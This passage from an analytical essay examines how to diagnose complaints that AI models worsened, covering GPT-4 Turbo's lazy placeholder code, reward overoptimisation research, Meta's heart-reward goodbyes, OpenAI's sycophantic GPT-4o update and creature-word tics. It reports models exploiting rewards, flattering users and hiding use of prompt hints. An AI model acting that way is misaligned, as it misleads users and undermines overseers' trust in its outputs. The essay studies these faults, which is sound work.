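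Lynch's test therefore needed more dates as controls. With 140 completions for each of the twelve months, a tester could see whether December stood out or the months varied without a pattern. His 954 completions cost about $28, if the summary's figure covers both months, so this larger test would have cost about $50 per task. It should also have used several tasks and several days in each month, since a single day could be unusual.

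Even a confirmed difference in length would not have shown that the model was lazier in December. Lynch did not report how many programs were complete. If an unfinished program is half as long as a finished one, a rise of ten percentage points in unfinished programs would shorten the average by 5%. Slightly shorter comments in every program would have the same effect and do no harm. Longer answers are also not necessarily more complete. One user found that promising GPT-4 a tip produced longer responses. But when Gauthier added a prompt that promised a $2,000 tip and said the user was blind and had no hands, scores on his coding benchmark fell.

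The dates do not fit the winter explanation either. Mollick and others were complaining in November, when a correctly dated system prompt would not have mentioned December. Lynch tested only May and December, so his results do not show whether November had any effect. An effect caused by December dates should also have disappeared in January, but Gauthier still found lazy coding in a snapshot released in April.

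### Aider's laziness benchmark

Gauthier's benchmark came closer to measuring what users meant by laziness. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks taken from popular Python projects. In each task, the model has to turn a long method of a class into a separate function, which is mostly cutting and pasting. A lazy model writes the function's first line and then a comment such as "include original method body". An automatic check counts the program's syntax elements before and after to detect whether the new function is much smaller than the old method.

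Aider can tell a model to write its edits in different formats. In the older format, the model writes a block of existing code followed by its replacement. In a unified diff, the standard format for showing changes to code, it marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. These are the shares of tasks that each snapshot completed, from Gauthier's December post and Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*:

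| Snapshot | Older format | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, `gpt-4-0613` | 26% | 59% |
| November 2023, `gpt-4-1106-preview` | 20% | 61% in the post, 50.6% on the leaderboard |
| January 2024, `gpt-4-0125-preview` | Better than November, no figure | 33.7% |
| April 2024, `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | 21.4% | 34.1% |

With unified diffs, the November snapshot left lazy comments on four tasks, down from 12 in the older format, so it could do much more of the work than it had been doing. Gauthier thought the model wrote more rigorously because software, not a person, normally reads a diff. Since the weights were the same in both tests, the result supports the distinction that *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* drew between capability and behaviour.

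The score also reflects problems other than laziness. In the older format, the November snapshot failed about 71 of the 89 tasks but left lazy comments on only 12. With diffs, it completed about 36 more tasks, but the number with lazy comments fell by only eight. In the other failures, the model may have left out code without a comment or written edits that Aider could not apply.

The table also does not show whether GPT-4 Turbo was lazier than its predecessor. The two snapshots scored about the same with diffs, but 28% of the files were too long for the June version's context window. The June version completed about 82% of the roughly 64 tasks that did fit, compared with November's 61% on all the tasks. However, the files that fit were the shorter ones, and Gauthier did not publish the November snapshot's score on those tasks alone.

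The January results partly contradict OpenAI's claim of a fix. With unified diffs, the new snapshot scored 33.7%, compared with 50.6% for November's, and Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* concluded that it "seems lazier". In the older format it did better than November's, so OpenAI's claim may have been true of some prompts. The drop with unified diffs is 15 tasks, and if we treat the runs as independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. Errors in the diff format are an unlikely cause, because the January snapshot followed the format more often (47.2% of tasks, compared with 39.3%). But the November snapshot's two scores differ by about nine tasks, and Aider does not explain why, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

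Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) called the April snapshot the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin", although Aider's leaderboard puts it slightly ahead of the January snapshot. Gauthier kept the November snapshot as Aider's default. GPT-4o later scored 62.9% with the older edit format.

Users kept complaining after January. In the Cursor forum thread *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, one user said that Turbo models were lazy and did not follow instructions, which had put them off buying licences for a whole team. The thread opened with Aider's result, so it isn't independent evidence of a fault.

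These results do not test Altman's remark of 4 February, which was about ChatGPT. Aider called the API with its own instructions, while ChatGPT certainly had a different prompt and may have had different weights.

### Evidence for each possible cause

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or data choices in training | Placeholders appeared through the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt | OpenAI has not published the rewards or the data |
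| A cheaper model | GPT-4 Turbo was faster and cost less | It solved more short exercises at the first attempt |
| ChatGPT's system prompt | A change of instructions altered the number of lazy comments | No evidence that the prompt changed in November |
| Output limits | None | A limit would cut code off, not replace it with a comment |
| Longer tasks | GPT-4 Turbo accepted much longer files, and laziness was more common on long files | No data on what users sent |
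| Rising standards | Complaints about GPT-4 went back to the summer | Standards rose slowly in the Arena votes, and a missing function is a fault by any standard |

OpenAI's comments on the complaints make a training cause plausible. The company said that training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour. If so, a new version could be lazier even if nobody had rewarded short answers or chosen different data.

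The habit also existed before GPT-4 Turbo. *Towards Autonomous Hypothesis Verification via Language Models with Minimal Guidance* (2023) includes code that GPT-4 wrote in September 2023. One function should have queried a language model but only returns the words "Placeholder response". The paper suggests that training adjusted the model to write this way, or that its training data contained many such examples. The second explanation involves no reward, because tutorials often leave gaps for the reader to fill in, and a model that learned to predict them could leave the same gaps.

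*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that later models, including GPT-4o, left out required parts of long answers. It conjectures that raters marked down long-winded answers in training, which taught the models to write shorter ones. But it also says that some reward models gave detailed answers higher scores, which led models to write too much. The experiment measured only the answers, so it can't show which rewards produced them.

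The evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was a weaker, cheaper model is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentions benchmarks on which it solved fewer coding problems than before, but Aider's short exercises gave the opposite result. The article also mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled the model, meaning it had trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Semafor noted that lazier answers would save OpenAI money, which is a motive but not evidence that the company acted on it.

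I lean—

tentatively—towards a habit in the November weights as the source of the placeholders, because they appeared through the API and the complaints followed a release. To test this, OpenAI could have run the weights from before and after 11 November with the same system prompt on the requests that users complained about. Outsiders could have run the June and November snapshots several times on the 64 Aider tasks that fitted both, and counted the placeholders. That would have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo was lazier than its predecessor on the same work. Neither result would have separated a faulty reward from the training data or from chance differences between training runs, and the public record does not settle which of them, if any, was the cause.

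## Testing whether training rewarded the fault

The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo suggested that the fault came from the model's weights, but could not show whether the model learned it because training rewarded it. To test this, it helps to first work out what we would expect to see if the model had learned to exploit its reward.

Suppose the developers of a coding model used a reward that favoured short replies, and the model now rewrites functions without the tests that users ask for. We should then expect the following:

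- The omissions begin with a new version, because a reward acts only during training.
- They occur wherever that snapshot runs, on the developer's own API or a cloud platform, and also under a neutral prompt that doesn't mention length.
- The training reward gives an answer without tests a higher score than the same answer with tests.
- The omissions become more common from one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) to the next, while the reward rises and the quality of the answers falls.

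Users can check the start date and compare platforms. Normally only the developer can check the reward scores and checkpoints, which distinguish reward exploitation from other training faults.

A habit that training rewarded can also be rare under a neutral prompt if the developers applied the reward only under a particular system prompt.

### How quality can fall while the reward rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality rose and then fell during training. The experiment is dated because it used GPT-3 models far smaller than today's, but later research still builds on it.

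Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. They called it the gold model. They used its verdicts on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to score well on a proxy. The gold model's average score followed this curve:

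$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in the gold score since the start of reinforcement learning, in standard deviations. $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model at the start and $\pi$ is the model after some training. The KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid t)}\right]$$

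which compares how probable an answer $y$ to a task $t$ is now with how probable it was at the start, averaged over the answers that the trained model writes. A divergence of 4 means that a typical answer has become about 55 times as probable, since $e^4 \approx 55$. The square root $d$ serves as the distance that training has moved the model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink as the distance grows.

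The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | Gain in gold score $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$. A team that watched only that score would see steady progress up to $d = 12$, even though almost all of the real gain has disappeared by that point.

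Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will score longer answers higher even when extra length no longer helps. They had seen models trained this way write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality began to fall later.

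The curve cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Distances also can't be compared between methods. For example, picking the best-scoring of $n$ answers raises the score with much less KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, and follows a different formula. Real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the gold model leaves out this source of error.

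*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the errors that matter are those among the best answers. A reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly gave nearly optimal results at moderate distances. When the reward misranked the best answers, results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

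Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best possible gain by about 40%. Their experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the reward, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, so the law still needs testing with human raters and full training.

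Developers can also collect new ratings and retrain the reward model as they go. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each round.

Quality starts to fall at different distances in different models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one training method severely overoptimised a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion reached similar distances without immediate collapse. A developer therefore has to measure quality at each checkpoint. Users can't reconstruct how quality changed with distance, because they see only the released snapshots, and the developer may have changed the reward between them.

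### Other ways a fault gets into the weights

If a fault starts with a new version and follows the snapshot across platforms and prompts, it is probably in the weights. But several things besides a reward could have put it there:

| Source of the fault | How a model could come to leave out tests | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Tutorials often show a function without tests | The habit exists before fine-tuning |
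| Fine-tuning examples | The example answers leave out tests | It appears during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning |
| Distillation | A smaller model imitates a larger one that leaves them out | The larger model has the same habit |
| Safety tuning | The model becomes too cautious about writing code that runs | Omissions cluster in requests that resemble forbidden ones |
| Forgetting | Training on other skills weakens this one | Coding scores fall during a stage that contained no code |
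| Chance | Training runs differ even on the same data | A second run with the same recipe lacks the habit |

These sources can also involve a reward. Safety tuning, for instance, often uses one. If that reward gives high scores to needless refusals, the fault is both a side effect of safety tuning and reward exploitation.

A fault in a finished model may come from an early stage of training, and when developers of open models publish intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can test which stage it was. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested OLMo-3 after each of four stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The researchers put a hint at an answer into the prompt and measured how often the model followed it. The rate peaked after fine-tuning on examples and fell in both later stages, so reinforcement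 learning did not cause the habit.

The model's tendency to hide that it had used the hint was lowest after fine-tuning, rose during DPO and did not fall again afterwards. A user would probably describe both problems in the same complaint, though they came from different stages of training.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tracked which parts of the prompt drove a smaller OLMo-3 model's errors. It also found that fine-tuning on examples had the largest effect, and that reinforcement learning changed the pattern only modestly. But it only studied errors that already existed early in fine-tuning, so the result doesn't cover errors that reinforcement learning introduced.

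Bad data and a bad reward are sometimes hard to tell apart. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2 had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction. The developers had collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o's grades to choose the preferred answer in each pair. In some pairs, the preferred answer was the harmful one. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely each one matched the change in behaviour. Retraining the model without the top 30,000 reduced harmful answers by 63%, and keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced them by 78%.

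DPO has no separate reward, so the choice of preferred answer serves as one. The model learned a behaviour that the labels favoured but the designers did not want, which fits the definition of reward exploitation, although the remedy was to correct the data. The same method also showed that DPO had taught the model to put titles in bold and to give longer answers to short greetings, habits that users might well complain about.

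### Ranking the evidence

The strongest test is to remove the suspected reward, train again and see whether the fault disappears. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, came close to this ideal at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

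| Weight of the Love reward | Love reactions | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, and when hearts had the largest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

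Han and colleagues varied only the weight, so the result is good evidence that the reward caused the goodbyes. They compared only one model at each weight, and single training runs can differ by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a steady rise in a word that was known to increase the reward. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from another reward model. The goodbyes may also account for only part of the fall, since the researchers thought that training harder for hearts left less room for improvement elsewhere.

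Retraining is sometimes affordable. Each of Meta's runs used 256 GPUs for one to two days, which would cost about $15,000 to $31,000 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, but the developer can often repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model from the same family.

Cursor's corrections to its coding model are weaker evidence of the same kind. Besides the needless clarifying questions, Jackson and colleagues describe a fault in how the model called tools, such as commands that read a file. The team discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so these calls never received a bad score, and the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. But they published no failure rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell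 how large the effect was.

The next best evidence comes from tracing the behaviour across checkpoints. If the behaviour is absent after fine-tuning and grows steadily during reinforcement learning, pretraining and the fine-tuning examples are unlikely causes. But developers usually combine several rewards in one stage, so tracing identifies the stage but not which reward caused the behaviour.

Scoring paired answers can identify the reward. For each task $t_i$, engineers take an answer with the fault and one without it, and compute the average difference in reward:

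$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\, r(t_i, y_i^{\text{fault}}) - r(t_i, y_i^{\text{plain}}) \,\right]$$

The two answers should differ only in the fault being tested, as far as possible. To check whether a reward favours answers without tests, it is better to delete the tests from a complete answer than to compare two separately written answers, which may also differ in style or correctness. People should judge the same pairs blind. If the reward scores the answer without tests higher and people also prefer it, the reward has worked as intended, and the complaint reflects a difference in taste.

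A positive $\Delta$ shows that training encouraged the fault, but the model may have had the habit already. I rank this below tracing for that reason, though the order depends on the question—

a developer who already knows that the habit arose in reinforcement learning will learn more from the paired scores.

Comparing released versions from outside comes fourth. It can show that the behaviour changed, when it changed and by how much, but not whether a reward or another source in the table caused the change, unless the developer has also published checkpoints or training data.

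Complaints alone are the weakest evidence that training rewarded the fault. A surge of similar reports on the day of a release is a good reason to run the other tests, but a new system prompt or a faulty server could also cause one.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from its own monitoring and users' feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

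OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, according to the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In it, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that, as a result, the model gave answers that were overly supportive but disingenuous.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was more detailed but more tentative. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

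A simple example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on user ratings. If the primary reward has a weight $w$ and the ratings have the rest, flattery changes the total by

$$-2w + 3(1-w) = 3 - 5w$$

At $w = 0.8$, flattery costs one point, so training discourages it. Suppose each of three changes lowers $w$ by 0.1. Any one of them alone leaves a penalty of half a point, and an engineer who tests them separately sees no problem. All three together bring $w$ down to 0.5, and flattery now gains half a point. (OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, and its changes may have interacted in other ways.)

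Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured it. The company launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

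The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it partly relied on the same signal. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery when they read a single answer, a model that learned to flatter from their ratings will also do well in the test. Meta had the same problem, since its most exploitative version also received the most hearts. A useful test has to measure something that the reward does not, such as whether the model corrects a user's false claim.

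Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploitation is harder to sustain when the reward comes from real users, because people with work to do are unforgiving. They add that the reward must truly capture what users want. A programmer soon notices a missing edit, but someone who asks for advice on a personal decision may like a flattering answer and not find out for months that it was bad.

The rollback is strong evidence that the April update caused the sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward did, because the rollback undid all the changes at once. OpenAI described its explanation as an "early assessment", said that each change "may have played a part", and said user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't mention retraining the model without the new reward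 in either account, or report how that reward scored sycophantic answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly criticizes the wider research as mostly observational and often unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

The reward is still the most plausible explanation, since the company knew what it had changed and had seen users rate agreeable answers more highly. But the published evidence does not confirm this, so it remains the company's well-informed judgment.

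An improvement after a prompt change doesn't show that the old prompt caused the fault. The prompt change on Sunday night made the model better, even though OpenAI says the problem came from training.

### Creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI had better evidence when it traced the cause of the goblin mentions in its later models. The investigation began after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Mentions of both words had risen, with "gremlin" up 52%.

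The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of the creature words. The first evidence that training also contributed is that the Nerdy reward favoured these words in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI found this with help from its Codex agent, and no other reward stood out as clearly.

OpenAI did not say how many datasets it checked. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If the reward had been neutral and the datasets independent, it would have favoured the creature words in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. That would be only moderate evidence, because OpenAI looked at several rewards and picked the one that stood out. With a few hundred datasets, chance would be an implausible explanation. The reward was also supposed to favour playfulness, and playful answers are more likely to mention a goblin, so the answers with creature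 words may have scored higher because they were more playful. Replacing only the creature word in each answer would have tested this.

The tracing across checkpoints adds independent support. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so a paired test on the reward would not have predicted that mentions would rise in parallel without that prompt. OpenAI attributed this to transfer, in which the model carried a habit learned in one setting into others. Fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

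In the ranking above, this case combines the second and third kinds of evidence. It is the best-documented link between a habit that users noticed in a major chat model and a particular reward, but it lacks a controlled retraining. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so even if the goblins disappear from later models, we won't know how much each change contributed. The goblin metaphors are a matter of style. OpenAI didn't claim that they made answers less correct, and the case includes no measurement of true quality falling as the reward rose.

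GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the fix came too late for it. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with a habit that had spread through the training data and no longer depended on the prompt that first produced it. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so users could run the same tasks both ways and count the mentions.

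## Combining the tests on one complaint

Users can run six of the tests with an API account and some saved work, but not the one that requires retraining a model without the suspected reward. No single test can identify the cause, because each gives the same result for at least two causes.

The table shows what to expect if the complaint has only one cause. "Old snapshot against new" means sending the same requests to both dated versions through the API today. "Restored settings" means bringing back the earlier prompt, effort level and harness version. Rising standards and harder tasks share a row because tests that reuse old requests can't separate them.

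| Cause | Saved answers against new ones, judged blind | Old snapshot against new | Bare API against app | Second platform | Restored settings | Version boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising standards or harder tasks | No preference | New one as good or better | No difference | No difference | No change | Gradual, no clear start |
| Serving fault | Old answers win, if the fault is common enough | No difference, unless the fault affects one version only | No difference, unless they use separate servers | Other platform better | No change | Starts and stops with deployments |
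| Changed prompt or setting | Old answers win | No difference | API better | No difference | Answers recover | Starts with an app or prompt update |
| Fault from training | Old answers win | Old one better | Equally bad | Equally bad | Usually no change | Starts with new weights |

The second-platform test relies on both companies running the same weights. Anthropic promises this for Claude models with the same snapshot date. For open-weight models, the hosts' software can differ, as it did for Kimi K2, so a difference in results between two hosts doesn't show which one has the fault.

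### Which test to run first

Checking the dates comes first because it takes almost no effort. If the trouble began months after the snapshot's release, training is an unlikely cause. If it began on release day, the date rules out much less. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed the bug without releasing new models, yet if the bug was there from the launch, the bad answers started with the new weights and appeared in both the API and Codex, as we would expect from a training fault.

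The next test compares the app with the bare API. It takes about an hour, costs a small amount in API fees, and separates faults in the app from faults in the model or its servers.

The blind comparison takes longer because somebody has to read perhaps a hundred pairs of answers, but it is the best way to find out whether the answers got worse.

If the API's answers are good, the tester should restore the old settings one at a time. More effort improves the answers even of a model that hasn't got worse, so an improvement after changing the effort level is informative only if the tester restored its exact old value. If the API's answers are bad too, the tester should compare the old snapshot with the new one. The tester should try the second platform last, because it may require a new account and mainly helps to separate a serving fault from a training fault.

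### An invented complaint

Suppose a programmer's coding app has started leaving out the tests when asked to rewrite a function. The programmer has saved requests and answers from the spring. The probabilities below are illustrative.

Before any test, the programmer gives rising standards (including harder tasks) a probability of 0.50, a serving fault 0.15, a changed prompt or setting 0.25 and a training fault 0.10. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each cause $H_i$ after a test result $E$:

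$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The programmer resends some of the requests through the app and the API. Only the app's answers look worse. A changed prompt would normally produce this result, so it gets a likelihood of 0.90. A serving fault gets 0.30, because it might affect only the app's servers. Rising standards also get 0.30, because the programmer knows which answers came from the app and may judge them more harshly. A training fault gets 0.05, because it should affect both.

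Blind raters then compare the app's new answers with the saved ones and prefer the saved ones. This result has a probability of 0.80 given any real fault and 0.01 given rising standards alone.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the API result | After the API test | Likelihood of the blind result | After both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising standards | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Serving fault | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
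| Changed prompt or setting | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Training fault | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

For the changed prompt, the API test gives 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The four products add up to 0.425, and 0.225 / 0.425 is 0.53.

The blind test's likelihoods are realistic if the test uses about a hundred pairs. If nothing has changed, the saved answers win at least 62 of 100 pairs about 1% of the time. If they would win 65% of pairs in the long run, they win at least 62 nearly 80% of the time.

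If the raters had shown no preference, the probability of rising standards would have increased to 0.73. Before either test is run, the blind comparison can be expected to remove about twice as much uncertainty as the API test (0.57 bits compared with 0.26, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss).

People who start from different priors may still end up close together:

| Starting point | Priors: standards, serving, prompt, training | After both tests |
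|---|---|---|
| A sceptic about complaints | 0.90, 0.03, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.77, 0.02 |
| Trouble began with a new model | 0.20, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 | <0.01, 0.15, 0.77, 0.07 |
| The provider has just admitted a server fault | 0.20, 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 | <0.01, 0.57, 0.42, 0.01 |

The sceptic and the person who suspected training now agree on the most likely cause. The last row differs because the two tests do little to distinguish a serving fault from a changed prompt. The API result is only three times as likely under a changed prompt as under a serving fault, and the blind result is equally likely under both. Anyone who initially thought a serving fault more than three times as likely as a changed prompt will therefore still think it more likely. Restoring the old settings is the obvious next test.

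The likelihoods matter as much as the priors. If the programmer had saved only the best answers from the spring, those answers might beat the new ones half the time even if the model had no fault. Raising the likelihood from 0.01 to 0.50 gives rising standards a final probability of 0.25. The likelihood of 0.05 for a training fault assumes that the app and the API run the same weights, which need not be true. OpenAI offers the model used in ChatGPT under the API alias `chat-latest`, but recommends other models for production, so someone who compares ChatGPT with one of those may be comparing different weights. Raising this likelihood to 0.50 gives a training fault a final probability of 0.16.

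The calculation also assumes that errors in the tests are independent. If the programmer gives the raters the same app answers that already looked bad in the API test, a batch that is bad by chance can count as evidence twice, so the blind test needs new answers.

### Where the procedure fails

This use of Bayes' rule assumes that the complaint has exactly one cause. Two of the changes that hurt Claude Code in spring 2026 overlapped, so a user who restored the old effort level in early April would still have had the caching bug and would have seen only a partial recovery, a result the table doesn't include. For the same reason, the final 0.01 means only that the programmer's rising standards are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they may be part of it.

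An alias can move to a new model between two tests. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, but doesn't describe how the model's behaviour changed. If a provider doesn't announce updates, the user needs a change-detection test, and some of these tests no longer work on new models. GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature, which rules out log-probability tracking and border inputs.

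Without saved answers, the user can't do the blind comparison, and the probability of rising standards in the example would stay at 0.35. If the provider still offers the old snapshot, the user can generate new answers from it and compare them with the current model's, but this tests only for a change in the weights.

Providers retire old snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, including some chat and Codex models, but may give only about two weeks for previews. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI doesn't explain on its page why it got less than six. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*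 acknowledges that retiring models limits research and repeats the company's commitment to preserve their weights. Anthropic could therefore rerun an old model years later to investigate a complaint, but outsiders usually could not.

A harness tuned for a new model can make the old one look worse than it was. The length limit that Anthropic added for Opus 4.7 also hurt Opus 4.6, so switching back to Opus 4.6 in the updated tool would not have restored the March product. Each model needs to be tested in the harness version it came with.

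The bare API has its own software too. According to *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, the same fine-tuned model repeatedly gave different answers through two of OpenAI's API endpoints, even at temperature zero. The post suggests the newer endpoint may encode prompts differently, but only OpenAI can confirm this. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also changed how the newer endpoint preserves reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation, so an old harness could behave differently with the new model even if the model is no less capable.

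Faults that appear only in long sessions are the easiest to miss. If the saved requests are all single messages, both the app and the API will answer them well, and the raters will have no preference. The calculation would then wrongly favour rising standards as the explanation. To test for such a fault, the user has to replay a whole session, including the pauses.

### What to save before anything goes wrong

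Research guidance is a good model for what to record. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report the exact model or tool version, the date and every parameter they set. It also recommends recording the defaults, because providers change them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI made background compaction of long conversations the default in its Agents API, which was still in beta. A log of only the settings a developer had chosen would not show that change.

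For a user who may later want to check a complaint, the record should contain:

- the full request, including the system prompt where visible, files, earlier turns and tool descriptions in their original order
- the full answer, with any tool calls and their results
- the model ID, the platform, the API endpoint and the harness version
- all settings, including effort, temperature and length limits left at their defaults
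- the time and time zone, the session or request identifier, and any long pauses
- whether the user accepted the answer at the time

The last item isn't in the guidance, but without it the user can't show later that the standard has changed. For coding work, the user should also save the project in version control, because the same request can get a different answer once the files change.

Some OpenAI models also return a system fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the backend configuration. It is worth logging, but it can only reveal a change. Users can't restore an earlier configuration by requesting its fingerprint.

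Saving everything is expensive and may be a privacy risk, so saving a hundred randomly chosen requests each month, with personal details removed, would be a reasonable compromise. The user should keep them outside the provider's platform. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. Users who logged nothing can still export their API usage by key and model from Anthropic's console, but the export shows only which models they called, not the models' answers.

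A good record also helps the provider. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults of spring 2026 because people sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### What a provider would have to publish

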